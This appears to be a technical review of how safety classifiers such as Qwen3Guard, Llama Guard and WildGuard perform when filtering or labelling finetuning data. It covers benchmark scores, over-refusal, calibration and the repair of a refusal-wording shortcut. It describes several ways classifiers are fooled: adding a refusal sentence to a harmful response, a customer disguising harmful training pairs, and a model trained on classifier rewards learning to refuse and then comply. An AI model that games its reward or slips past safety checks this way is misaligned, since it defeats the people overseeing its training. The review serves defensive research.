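Qwen3Guard's F1 score on ToxicChat is 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another set of labeled prompts, strict mode scores higher, with 91.4 against 76.0. Loose mode doesn't flag the prompts that Qwen3Guard calls controversial, so switching to it can only lower recall. The F1 score on ToxicChat rises anyway, so ToxicChat's annotators must have considered a large share of those prompts acceptable. Aegis's annotators considered many such prompts harmful.

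A classifier with only two labels applies a single cutoff, so it will be wrong by one of these standards. Qwen's researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter version without the "controversial" label, and it scored 71.1 on ToxicChat and 86.1 on Aegis. At the same stage of training, the version with the label scored 80.9 on ToxicChat in loose mode and 90.9 on Aegis in strict mode.

These results are also a reason for caution about Qwen3Guard's headline average. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives 90.0 for the largest model on seven collections of English prompts, against 85.8 for WildGuard and 87.0 for another classifier, PolyGuard. But that average uses whichever of Qwen3Guard's two modes, strict or loose, did better on each collection. A trainer labelling new data has no correct labels to show which mode is better. Over the same collections, the strict mode alone averages 86.2 and the loose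 mode 86.3, about level with the other two classifiers.

Qwen's researchers found that these policy differences were larger for prompts than for responses. They suggest this is because some benchmark designers let borderline prompts through and trust the chatbot to answer them safely, while others want to stop anything risky before it reaches the chatbot. For example, if a user asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, the first kind of designer would label the prompt safe because the natural answer is a warning, but the second might label it unsafe because someone could misuse the answer.

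For training data, the first approach usually makes more sense if the dataset includes responses that can also be checked. If the dataset contains only prompts, and the trainer plans to attach a refusal to each one the classifier flags, strict labels will teach the model to decline many questions it could have answered safely.

### Telling errors from disagreements

A classifier can get a low F1 score because it misapplied its own rules, because the test's labels follow different rules, or because some of those labels are wrong. Only the first is the classifier's error, but all three lower the score in the same way.

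Even tests of clear-cut harm contain disputable cases. Waibl and colleagues set out to include only unambiguous prompts, and two of them approved each one. Most of the examples they print are clear, such as a question about how to break someone's eardrum. But they also count as harmful a question about how to avoid being recognized at an orgy. That question concerns privacy at what may be a legal event, and a classifier that labels it safe is counted as missing a harmful prompt. Other examples concern emotional manipulation or taking credit for a colleague's ideas, which are unkind but don't fit neatly into any of Llama Guard's 14 categories. Some of Llama Guard 4's 30% miss rate may therefore reflect a policy narrower than the test's. That is unlikely to explain all of it, since most of the test's 11 kinds of harm overlap with Llama Guard's list.

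ShieldGemma's policy covers four kinds of harm. Hu found that the model missed 50.2% of harmful items across six benchmarks, including most of those in BeaverTails, which has 14 harm categories. Llama Guard 3, which also has 14 categories, missed 34.5%. The benchmarks include statements and conversations as well as prompts, so these figures don't measure prompt classification alone, but they show that a broad list of categories doesn't guarantee high recall.

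People disagree about the labels too. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that annotators who relabeled prompts from WildGuardMix, the dataset that accompanies WildGuard, disagreed with 27.5% of the original labels. Of all the prompts, 15.2% changed from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Changes from safe to harmful were more common among prompts written to disguise a harmful purpose (18.7%) than among ordinary prompts (7.0%).

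If a quarter of the labels are open to dispute, a classifier that scores 89 on similar data may have learned the labelling habits of the people and models that labelled the benchmark, and we can't conclude that it is right about harm 89% of the time. For example, WildGuard scores 88.9 on WildGuardTest, whose labels come from the same project as its training data.

Agreement improves when the judges know which rules to apply. Hu had two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, relabel 150 items from six benchmarks, including WildGuard's. The models saw each benchmark's published policy but not its labels. They agreed with the labels at 0.89 and 0.87, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The *Paved with True Intents* annotators were people and worked on different items, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, it suggests that much of the disagreement is about which rules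 apply rather than how to apply them.

A trainer can use the same idea to check a classifier before relying on it, by writing down what the finished model should refuse, labelling some of the actual data by that standard, and counting the classifier's misses and false alarms. A fairly small sample can be enough if it contains many harmful prompts. In Hu's tests, about 100 items per benchmark gave a stable ranking of the models, but half of Hu's items were harmful. If only 1% of the trainer's data is harmful, a random sample of 200 prompts will contain two harmful ones on average, which is too few to estimate recall. The trainer would need to add harmful prompts from elsewhere, ideally ones that resemble what the customer's users write.

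### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

XSTest and OR-Bench both test for over-refusal. XSTest pairs harmless prompts that contain alarming words, like "How do I kill a Python process?", with similar prompts that are really unsafe. Both tests matter for finetuning because if a classifier reacts to alarming words, any model trained on its labels will learn to do the same.

Safety classifiers differ a good deal in accuracy. Suleymanov and colleagues used 180 items from XSTest and had the classifiers judge whole exchanges, not prompts alone. WildGuard was right about 97% of them, Llama Guard 4 about 94% and Llama Guard 3 about 82%. Hu tested general-purpose models on XSTest prompts and found that even the more balanced ones raised more false alarms there than on ordinary offensive dialogue. Across all of Hu's benchmarks, the general-purpose model Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless content,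 including a statement by someone who had found coming out to their parents hard but freeing. The four dedicated safety classifiers all had lower false-alarm rates than the general-purpose models' average of 33%, which is a good reason not to use just any chat model as a labeller.

Results for Llama Guard 3 on harmless prompts conflict sharply. Huang and colleagues tested it on 5,711 harmless prompts, 40% from ToxicChat and the rest from sources that included WildGuard's test set and ordinary questions with typos and other noise. It labelled only 57% correctly, compared with 64% for Llama Guard 4 and about 92% each for WildGuard and Granite Guardian. At Llama Guard 3's error rate, a trainer would lose more than 4,200 of the 9,900 harmless prompts in the earlier example.

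Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found the opposite. Llama Guard 3 correctly labelled 97.3% of the harmless prompts, which came almost entirely from ordinary conversations. It caught 22% of Young's harmful prompts, which were mostly jailbreaks, compared with 96% of those in the test by Huang and colleagues.

The difference in prompts probably explains some of this, but it seems unlikely to explain why the classifier looks far too strict in one study and far too lax in the other. The method may also matter, since Huang and colleagues had a language model decide whether each prediction was correct, while Young used rules to extract a verdict from each classifier's output. Neither study settles Llama Guard 3's false-alarm rate on real prompts, so a trainer who plans to use it would need to measure that rate on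 their own data.

### Translation and classification requests

A customer may want to finetune a model to translate reviews or sort posts by sentiment. Any harmful text in this data is material for the model to process, and the request itself is routine.

Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues (*Multitask Mayhem*, 2024) wrote or collected 205 harmful prompts, about 50 for each of four tasks: writing text, writing code, translating and classifying. The chat models they tested refused all the text-writing prompts, but GPT-4o-mini carried out 91.8% of the translation requests and Llama-3.1-8B carried out 80.4% of the classification requests. The researchers then added moderation tools, including Llama Guard 3 on both prompts and responses, and concluded that these typically failed to reduce the number of harmful answers in translation and classification.

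Those models are now old, and the result is weak evidence of how well Qwen3Guard or Llama Guard 4 would do. It also involves a disagreement about policy. Most of the translation and classification prompts came from collections of hateful or biased statements. A classifier can't tell from the prompt alone whether a request to translate a hateful post comes from a moderator usefully deciding whether to remove it or from someone who wants to spread it in another language. If a trainer's dataset contains many tasks of this kind, the trainer has to specify in the policy whether processing hateful text is acceptable.

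### Other languages

Classifiers usually do worse outside English. When Qwen's researchers translated ToxicChat into Chinese, F1 scores fell from 53.8 to 46.6 for Llama Guard 3, from 70.8 to 65.6 for WildGuard, and from 82.8 to 78.7 for Qwen3Guard in loose mode.

The drops are much larger on RTP-LX, a multilingual collection of toxic prompts. WildGuard scores 93.9 in English, 53.1 in Japanese and 17.3 in Arabic, so its English score is a poor guide to its performance in other languages. Llama Guard 3 scores about the same in every language, but its English score is only 50.0. Qwen3Guard in strict mode does best, with 92.1 in English and 88.4 in Arabic.

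The choice of mode matters more in some languages than in others. In loose mode, Qwen3Guard's score falls from 74.8 in English to 43.5 in Arabic. Its strict score barely changes, so it must still be flagging most of the harmful Arabic prompts but labelling many more of them controversial. A trainer who chose loose mode after testing it only in English would let most of the harmful Arabic prompts through.

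These tests may favor Qwen3Guard. Qwen's researchers used their own translation models both for the Chinese versions of the tests and for some of the classifier's training data, so the two may share quirks of wording. Waibl and colleagues found a similar problem in their own test. A small Mistral model caught about 97% of the harmful prompts, but another Mistral-based model had written some of them. After the researchers had those prompts paraphrased, the small model's score fell to 94%, and no other system's score changed much.

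The other feature is policy. Qwen's Chinese tests include an in-house collection on politically sensitive topics, where Qwen3Guard scores 88.6 in strict mode and neither Llama Guard model reaches 20. Qwen3Guard's taxonomy has a category for political falsehood, while the closest category in Llama Guard's is elections. The gap of nearly 70 points reflects what Qwen wanted its classifier to catch, and a trainer who doesn't want a model to refuse political questions might prefer a classifier with the lower score.

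### Prompts newer than the benchmarks

A classifier may score higher on public test prompts than on unpublished ones, because the public prompts can end up in its training data or its developers may tune it until it does well on them. Young compared ten classifiers on public prompts and on 145 newly written ones, and Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

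The raw drop exaggerates the problem for some classifiers. All but ten of the new prompts were harmful, whereas more than a third of the public ones were harmless, and a classifier that rarely flags anything does well on harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but its overall error rates would give about 27% on the new mix of harmful and harmless prompts. The same calculation gives about 83% for Qwen3Guard, so the change in mix can't explain its result.

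Yet Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of the harmful prompts in *BELLS-O*, many of which were also new. About 27% were written by hand for the dataset, and about a third were generated with a language model. The prompts in *BELLS-O* state what the person wants, while most of Young's hide a harmful purpose behind an innocent reason for asking. Qwen3Guard seems to handle new requests well as long as they are direct. It is weaker on disguised ones, but Young's 145 prompts are too few, and too deliberately chosen, to show how often real users would get past it.

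## What misleads classifiers when they judge responses

Most training signals depend on labels for responses, because the model learns to write responses. A filter based only on the prompt would discard a question about bomb-making followed by a refusal, which is the kind of example a trainer wants to keep. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and a score steers its training, so the score has to come from judging those answers.

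### Why the prompt is a poor guide

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight chat models on the same 6,000 prompts, and a Gemini model labelled the 41,944 usable responses. About 53% of the prompts carried a "malicious" label, but only 3.7% of the responses were labelled harmful. Prompt and response labels agreed on 50.5% of the pairs, barely better than chance. At least one model gave a harmful response to 509 of the prompts, and all seven did so for only 18.

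The 50.5% figure overstates the gap somewhat, because two of the four prompt sources use "malicious" for prompt injections, which try to override a chatbot's instructions and need not ask for anything harmful. But *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) also found a mismatch between prompts and responses. Only 13% of the prompts rated risky led to harmful responses, and 32 harmful responses came from prompts rated harmless.

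Llama Guard 3 did badly on the pairs that Mishra and colleagues collected, even when it was given the response. It caught 45% of the harmful responses, and only 17% of the responses it flagged were harmful. Precision was low partly because harmful responses were rare, since the false-alarm rate works out to about 8%. After finetuning on roughly 30,000 of the pairs, the same classifier caught 88% of the harmful responses, with a precision of 75%. Some of that gain must come from learning the tendencies of the Gemini model that supplied the labels, but an 8-billion-parameter classifier can clearly do much better at this task than Llama Guard 3 does as released.

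### Scores on response benchmarks

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives these F1 scores for English responses:

| Classifier | XSTest | HarmBench | BeaverTails | SafeRLHF | Reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 89.8 | 84.5 | 67.9 | 45.2 | 72.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 88.9 | 83.3 | 68.6 | 42.5 | 59.3 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 94.7 | 86.3 | 84.4 | 64.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict | 92.1 | 87.2 | 86.6 | 70.5 | 84.0 |
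| Qwen3Guard (8B), loose | 93.7 | 86.5 | 85.5 | 64.2 | 83.3 |

Llama Guard 3 scores low on BeaverTails because it misses many harmful responses. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) report that it caught 53% of 1,733. Their figures imply a precision of about 95%, so a trainer who used it to filter similar data would lose few harmless examples but keep nearly half of the harmful ones.

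The SafeRLHF scores are less trustworthy. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured 44.4 for Llama Guard 3 in *GuardReasoner*, close to the 45.2 Qwen reported, but *Safety Reconstructed* reports 88.6. WildGuard's score is also higher there, at 92.4 instead of 64.2. All three sources agree within 0.2 points on Llama Guard 3's BeaverTails score, so the difference probably lies in the SafeRLHF items or their labels. The 45.2 is therefore weak evidence of a problem specific to Llama Guard 3.

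For the last column, Qwen's researchers gave BeaverTails prompts to reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and had people label the results. These reasoning traces are long and informal. A model may describe a harmful plan to reject it, or work out the details and then decline. Qwen3Guard's training data included such traces, which probably explains some of its 25-point lead over Llama Guard 4. Anyone finetuning a reasoning model on Llama Guard 4's labels would be relying on a classifier that scores much worse on these traces than on ordinary short answers.

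### When the prompt decides the label

A classifier can rely so heavily on the prompt that it hardly judges the response at all. It does need the prompt to interpret the response, because "Yes, ten minutes is enough" could be about cooking pasta or about poisoning someone.

In their calibration study, Liu and colleagues asked Llama Guard 3 to classify responses they had replaced with a single blank space, which can't be harmful. The average probability of "safe" was 62.9% for 100 safe prompts and 16.4% for 100 unsafe prompts.

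In a test with real text, *Safety Reconstructed* paired each of 250 safe responses once with a safe prompt and once with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompts, the share of responses labelled unsafe rose by 13 points for Llama Guard 4, 21 for Llama Guard 3, 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard in strict mode. ShieldGemma's labels didn't change. Some of the increase may be legitimate, because a few responses could mean something worse after an unsafe prompt. Qwen3Guard had the largest increase even though it has the best scores in the table above.

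In finetuning, these errors mean the classifier wrongly flags safe answers to harmful prompts. Such answers are scarce, and they are valuable because they show the model what to do instead of complying.

### How refusal wording became tied to the safe label

Feng and colleagues, several of whom work at Alibaba, Qwen3Guard's developer, studied the opposite error. A classifier that has learned to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety may overlook harmful instructions in a response that also contains a refusal.

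WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard, has 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. Of these, 10,651 are refusals, all labeled harmless. GuardReasoner's training data has 19,750 refusals to harmful prompts, of which 114 (0.6%) are labeled harmful. The two counts are not independent, since about two thirds of GuardReasoner's training set comes from WildGuard's.

The imbalance follows from how developers collect responses. They usually get the safe ones from safety-aligned models, which refuse, and the harmful ones from models without safety training, which comply. Hardly anyone collects responses that both refuse and comply. A classifier trained on this data can lower its loss by learning that refusal wording means "safe", and no examples in the data penalise this. Machine-learning researchers call this a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training without being the reason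 for it.

General-purpose language models used as judges have a similar weakness. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) reports that apologetic language and wordiness swayed their safety judgments, and *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites its finding that a judge's preferences shifted by up to 98%. Close agreement with people doesn't rule out this weakness, because most of the datasets used to check agreement don't control for such features. The paper suggests asking narrower questions, such as whether a response contains misinformation, instead of a general question about safety.

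### Measuring the shortcut

Feng and colleagues tested whether classifiers had learned the shortcut by adding one short refusal sentence to each of 282 harmful responses from WildGuardTest. They left the prompt and the harmful text unchanged, so the correct label was still "harmful". They tried three different refusal sentences, and counted a failure if a classifier flagged the original response but labelled it harmless after at least one of the additions. They also tried three control sentences that contained no refusal, to measure the effect of adding any text.

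These are the failure rates with the sentence at the start of the response, as a percentage of all 282:

| Classifier | Refusal added | Control added | Refusal added, after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | 37.7 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 18.1 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 6.4 | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 8.9 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 6.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |

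WildGuard's result is hard to explain without the shortcut. The effect also grew as the refusal became more complete. A fragment of one refusal sentence changed under 5% of WildGuard's labels, while the full sentence changed 21%.

The evidence is weaker for the larger Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard models. In this test, refusals misled the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 on 18 responses, and the controls misled it on 12. For the Qwen3Guard model of the same size, the counts were 17 and 11. Nearly all of its control failures came from a sentence that mentioned safety without refusing anything, so a cautious tone alone may be enough to mislead it.

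Llama Guard 3 did much worse on a second dataset, Aegis2. The larger model caught 200 of the 394 harmful responses, but it missed 94 of those 200 when a refusal was added in the worst of the three positions tested (start, middle and end). The 1-billion-parameter version missed 154 of the 192 it had caught, and Qwen3Guard's larger model missed 17 of about 350. Feng and colleagues don't report control results for Aegis2, so some of Llama Guard's additional misses may be due to added text of any kind, although the controls had little effect on WildGuardTest.

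Meta and Qwen haven't published the make-up of their training data, so the cause in their classifiers is a guess. Two classifiers trained on Aegis2 data support the explanation indirectly. Its developers added 5,200 safe responses that don't just refuse but offer other help, explain the danger or change the subject. Refusal wording is a less useful clue when safe responses take more forms. The two classifiers failed on 5.6% and 4.9% of the WildGuardTest responses, close to their control rates of 5.3% and 3.6%. However, they differ from the other classifiers in more than their training data.

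### Switching off the parts responsible

Feng and colleagues propose searching for a small set of attention heads and individual neurons that produce the classifier's mistake, then disabling them. The search doesn't change any weights. Attention heads carry information between tokens, and the neurons are in the layers between the heads.

Each part gets a switch, and training adjusts only the switches. It minimises

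L = 10 · L(keep) + L(cut) + 10 · L(sparse)

L(keep) is the classifier's loss with the selected parts turned off, measured on examples where it should go on behaving as before, half of them real refusals. L(cut) reverses the switches, leaving the selected parts on and the other switchable parts off, and measures how badly this version reproduces the mistaken "harmless" labels. Minimising it pushes the parts that cause the error into the selected group. L(sparse) grows with the number of parts selected and keeps the group small. The search uses up to 300 responses that had fooled the classifier and 150 ordinary ones. The researchers then set the weights of the selected parts to zero for good, so the repaired classifier costs no more to run. (The procedure for GuardReasoner differs slightly because it writes out its reasoning.)

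Across seven classifiers, the average failure rate at the start of WildGuardTest responses fell 79%, from 16.39% to 3.44%. The rate also fell from 20.35% to 4.14% on Aegis2 and from 17% to 4% on BeaverTails. Failures in the middle and at the end of responses fell too, although the search had used only sentences at the start. The average F1 score on unaltered WildGuardTest responses barely changed, from 75.3 to 75.0.

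That average doesn't show a change in Llama Guard 3's larger model. Its recall on WildGuardTest rose from 62% to 77%, but its precision, calculated from the published scores, fell from about 83% to 71%. This corresponds to an increase from 37 to 90 false alarms among 1,406 harmless responses. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the model flagging more responses overall, whether harmful or not. Qwen3Guard's larger model shows no such shift. It is also unclear how far the repair extends to other phrasings, because the tests after masking used the same three refusal sentences as the search.

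### What a probability of 0.95 is worth

Several training methods use the classifier's probability directly as a weight or a reward, so its calibration matters as well as its labels. Suppose a classifier gives each of 1,000 responses a p(safe) of 0.95. If it is well calibrated, about 50 of them are harmful. Liu and colleagues measured an average calibration error of 24 points for Llama Guard 3 on responses. If the classifier is overconfident by that much, about 290 of the responses are harmful, and a method that multiplies each response's loss by p(safe) would train on them at 95% of full weight.

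A classifier's error can vary a great deal with the data. According to *Safety Reconstructed*, Llama Guard 3's error is 2.5 points on XSTest responses and 26.6 on BeaverTails. Qwen3Guard's largest model has errors of 3.2 and 12.0 on the same two sets. Trainers who check calibration on only one of these sets could be badly wrong about the other.

A classifier's error also varies with the model that wrote the responses. On answers to jailbreak prompts, Liu and colleagues measured an error for Llama Guard 3 of 17.1 points on responses from an early Qwen model and 36.5 on those from Koala, an older chatbot. They suspect that classifiers trained on one model's responses generalise poorly to others. If so, a calibration check done at the start of finetuning may no longer hold by the end, because the model's style of answering changes during training.

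Corrections applied afterwards helped only a little at best. Temperature scaling, fitted on XSTest, reduced Llama Guard 3's average error on responses from 24.0 to 22.0 points. Another method, which estimates the classifier's bias from a blank input and divides it out, raised the error to 30.6 points, perhaps because the bias on a blank input is a poor guide to how the classifier treats a long exchange. MD-Judge, a classifier built only to judge responses, had the lowest error of the nine tested, at 11.4 points with no correction.

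*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a better-calibrated classifier for text and images. It outputs only a label and has a calibration error of 4.3 points, or 1.5 after temperature scaling. A comparison classifier that reasoned before its verdict put 99.8% of its scores at almost exactly zero or one. Such a classifier's reasoning settles the answer before it outputs the label, so the label's probability adds almost no information. When limited to a 1% false-alarm rate, the comparison classifier kept about a tenth of its recall.

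Cut-offs may not transfer between tasks either. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that the confidence scores of a classifier trained without a calibration term were unstable across different kinds of input, so a cut-off chosen for one kind was not valid for another. A trainer who sets a cut-off on single questions and answers would need to check it again before using it on other inputs, such as records of a model operating software.

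### What the finetuned model learns

If a classifier labels a response a refusal because it is worded like one, a filter based on that classifier lets through examples that apologise and then comply, and finetuning on them teaches the model to do the same. The finetuned model would resemble the damaged model that Tian and colleagues studied, which often began to refuse and then produced the harmful content. A test that checked only the opening words would count such answers as refusals.

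The risk is greater when the classifier's verdict is the reward, because the model can try many answers and training reinforces those that score well. Models trained this way can learn to open with a refusal and then comply. On Aegis2, the larger Llama Guard 3 already rated 49% of harmful responses safe. A refusal sentence could get another 94 rated safe, bringing the share to 73%. That figure assumes the model finds whichever of the three sentences works on each response, which reinforcement learning would train it to do.

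A separate refusal label can catch some of these cases. When an added refusal led the larger Qwen3Guard to wrongly label a response "safe", its refusal label also changed in only 19% of cases. In most of the others, it still labelled the response as compliance. When a prompt is harmful, a trainer could have a person check every response labelled both "safe" and "not a refusal". This check would be less effective with WildGuard, whose refusal label changed in 62% of such cases.

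Those checks would also turn up good answers that address a harmful request without refusing it, such as by explaining the danger or suggesting where to get help. These classifiers may judge such answers too harshly, because the prompt is harmful and the answers contain no refusal wording to offset that. Neither Feng and colleagues nor *Safety Reconstructed* tested the two effects together. If the effects do combine this way, training on the labels would push a model towards blunt refusals even where a more helpful answer was just as safe.

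## Removing or rewriting flagged training examples

The simplest way to use a safety classifier in finetuning is to filter the data before training. The trainer runs the classifier on each prompt with its response, drops the pairs it labels unsafe, and finetunes on the rest as usual. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* calls this rejection sampling. Filtering takes little compute because the classifier reads each example only once, and it works with any model because the training code stays the same.

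### Filtering a dataset that is entirely harmful

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* tests filtering in the worst case, where a malicious customer uploads nothing but harmful pairs. The researchers finetuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small safety-aligned model from Meta, for ten passes over PureBad, a harmful dataset that comes from the work of Qi and colleagues. They then gave the model harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HEx-PHI. These are the percentages of its answers that GPT-4o judged safe:

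| Training data | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 90.19 | 75.45 |
| PureBad, unfiltered | 3.27 | 4.85 |
| PureBad, filtered by Granite Guardian (2B) | 79.23 | 56.36 |
| PureBad, filtered by Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 56.35 | 40.61 |
| Disguised PureBad, filtered by Granite Guardian (2B) | 14.81 | 3.63 |
| Disguised PureBad, filtered by Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 26.92 | 19.09 |

PureBad contains only harmful examples, so a perfect filter would remove all of them and leave the model's scores unchanged. In the filtered runs, the model trained only on the examples the classifier missed. Granite Guardian missed 3% of the pairs, and training on them lowered the AdvBench score by 11 points. Llama Guard missed 18%, and the score fell by 34 points. Six times as many misses lowered the score only about three times as much, so the first few harmful examples seem to matter most.

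For the last two rows, the researchers simulated a customer trying to get past the filter by adding harmless-sounding text to every harmful answer, using a different text for each classifier. Granite Guardian's miss rate rose from 3% to 34%, and the finetuned model was almost as unsafe as with no filter. Llama Guard's miss rate rose only from 18% to 22%, yet the finetuned model's AdvBench score halved. Perhaps the pairs that got through were worse, and with so few pairs left to train on, chance may also play a large part.

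The text that misled Granite Guardian had almost no effect on the larger Llama Guard 3, which missed 19% of those pairs. A trainer who kept only the pairs that both classifiers label safe would therefore have missed at most 19%, instead of 34%. Using both would also produce more false alarms, because each classifier adds its own.

### A thousand mixed examples

Most customers upload useful data with some harmful examples in it. Suppose a file has 1,000 pairs, 100 of them harmful. The table below applies the miss rates measured on PureBad to this file. Those experiments do not give a false-alarm rate, so the table assumes 5% for both classifiers.

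| Filter | Harmful pairs kept | Good pairs lost | Pairs left | Harmful share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Granite Guardian | 3 | 45 | 858 | 0.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 18 | 45 | 873 | 2.1% |
| Granite Guardian, disguised data | 34 | 45 | 889 | 3.8% |

Llama Guard 3 had a false-alarm rate of roughly 8% on the responses that Mishra and colleagues collected. At that rate, the trainer would lose 72 good pairs instead of 45. Either loss is tolerable if spread evenly over the data, but more serious if the false alarms fall on one topic, such as drug doses in a medical dataset. The finished model would then be weakest on questions that matter to the customer.

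It is harder to say whether 18 harmful pairs among 855 good ones do much damage. In a similar experiment in *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) finetuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful questions and answers. The model complied with 98 of 100 AdvBench requests after training on the unfiltered data and 7 after training on data filtered with Llama Guard, compared with 4 before finetuning.

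*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* reports a less encouraging result from a similar experiment, which replaced 5% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with pairs from PureBad. After filtering by Granite Guardian, the model's AdvBench score was 55%, compared with 4% unfiltered. The same filter had achieved 79% when all of the data was harmful, but in that case only a handful of pairs remained after filtering. The filtered GSM8K mixture still contained thousands of mathematics problems, which can weaken refusals even without harmful data. It is unclear how much of the loss came from the mathematics and how much from harmful pairs that the filter missed.

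### Why dropping data teaches no refusals

A pair that the trainer drops adds nothing to the loss, so the model learns nothing from it. The remaining pairs mostly show the model answering requests. Even a perfect filter can therefore do no better than clean data, and finetuning on clean data often erodes refusals.

Removing flagged examples can't preserve refusals in a base model, because it has none. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) finetuned Meta's original LLaMA on 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a dataset from which a filter would have had little to remove. They read the finetuned model's answers to 50 malicious instructions and found 44 of the answers unsafe.

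The alternative is to keep the flagged prompt and replace its response with a refusal. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* did not rewrite flagged pairs, but it did measure what refusals add to filtering. The refusals came from a ready-made set that Bianchi and colleagues had published, and the rest of the training data was PureBad. The AdvBench scores were:

| | No refusals added | Refusals added |
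|---|---|---|
| No filter | 3.27 | 68.65 |
| Granite Guardian filter | 79.23 | 99.23 |

With both filtering and refusals, the model was safer than before finetuning, when it scored 90.19. The advantage of combining them was clearer on HEx-PHI, where the model scored 56% with filtering alone, 46% with refusals alone and 92% with both. In a 9:1:1 mixture of mathematics problems, harmful pairs and refusals, adding the filter raised the AdvBench score from 90% to 94% without lowering mathematics accuracy. However, the researchers measured capability with mathematics and multiple-choice tests, which would not reveal over-refusal.

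Adding refusals to the training data can also fail if the harmful examples stay in. In the experiment with dialogue summaries, Hu and colleagues added 100 of the same published refusals without filtering the data, and the model still complied with 93% of harmful requests.

False alarms do more harm when flagged examples are rewritten than when they are removed. At the assumed false-alarm rate of 5%, Granite Guardian would flag 142 of the 1,000 pairs in the example, 97 harmful and 45 harmless. Replacing all 142 responses with refusals would teach the model to decline 45 harmless requests, and nearly a third of all the refusals in the data would be responses to harmless requests. Having a person check the flagged pairs first would avoid this.

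The trainer also needs to know which part of the pair is unsafe. If both the prompt and the response are unsafe, a refusal is the right replacement for the response. If only the response is unsafe, a refusal would teach over-refusal, so dropping the pair or writing a proper answer is better. An unsafe prompt with a safe response should stay as it is. Getting both labels from Llama Guard takes two runs.

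### Where the refusals come from

A classifier doesn't write refusals, so the trainer has to get them from somewhere else. *Llama 2* (2023) describes one method, called context distillation, which Meta used to build Llama 2-Chat. Meta's researchers put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a harmful prompt, collected the model's safer answer, and finetuned the model to give that answer without the instruction.

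When the model had already answered well, the instruction tended to make the new answer vague and focused on generic concerns. The researchers therefore scored both answers with a safety reward model, trained on people's choices between responses, and kept the new one only if it scored higher. A safe/unsafe label would not have been enough, since both answers might be safe. For some prompts, they also used a template with instructions suited to the type of harm, such as to refute misinformation and point to better sources. People had assigned those types by hand, but a trainer today could use Llama Guard's category codes.

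Bianchi and colleagues had a different model write the refusals. They took 2,000 random questions from Anthropic's red-teaming data and had GPT-3.5-turbo turn them into instructions and write safe responses, most of which were refusals. They reviewed the responses by hand, then mixed between 100 and 2,000 of the pairs into the 20,000 Alpaca instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 pairs and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. Scores on general language benchmarks hardly changed.

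In one study, a model finetuned on data with 2,000 refusals gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from XSTest. A customer whose data contains many flagged prompts could have the same problem if the trainer replaces all of their responses with refusals, even if every flag is correct. The trainer can avoid this by rewriting only some of the flagged pairs and dropping the others, or by adding harmless prompts that resemble the flagged ones.

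The wording of the prompts also mattered. Models trained to refuse questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") more often than models trained to refuse instructions. Training on refusals to a customer's flagged prompts may likewise protect mainly against requests worded like that customer's.

### A classifier that checks the model's own refusals

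More recent work removes the outside writer. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, repair reasoning models whose refusals have weakened during training, and Llama Guard 3 decides which of the model's own answers to learn from. The method has four steps:

1. Put an instruction in front of each harmful prompt that tells a frozen copy of the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse.
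2. Collect the copy's reasoning and answer. For harmless prompts, collect an answer without any added instruction.
3. Run Llama Guard 3 on all the answers and discard those it labels unsafe.
4. Finetune the model on the rest, with the added instruction removed.

The reason for using the model's own answers is that they change it least. Let p be the probabilities that the model gives to its possible answers to a prompt, and α the chance that an answer drawn from p passes the classifier. Let p⁺ be p with the rejected answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one. Suppose the trainer wants the model to produce some other mixture r of accepted answers, perhaps one written by a larger model. Its distance from the original model is

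KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

The first term is how far the model must move to give only accepted answers. It is 0.69 if half of the model's answers pass and 3.0 if one in twenty does. The second term is zero only when r is p⁺, so any other source of answers moves the model further than necessary. In one test, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy after training on safety data from a DeepSeek model of similar size. The added instruction also changes the mix of answers, so the method is not quite optimal by this formula. Without the instruction, however, few answers to harmful prompts might pass.

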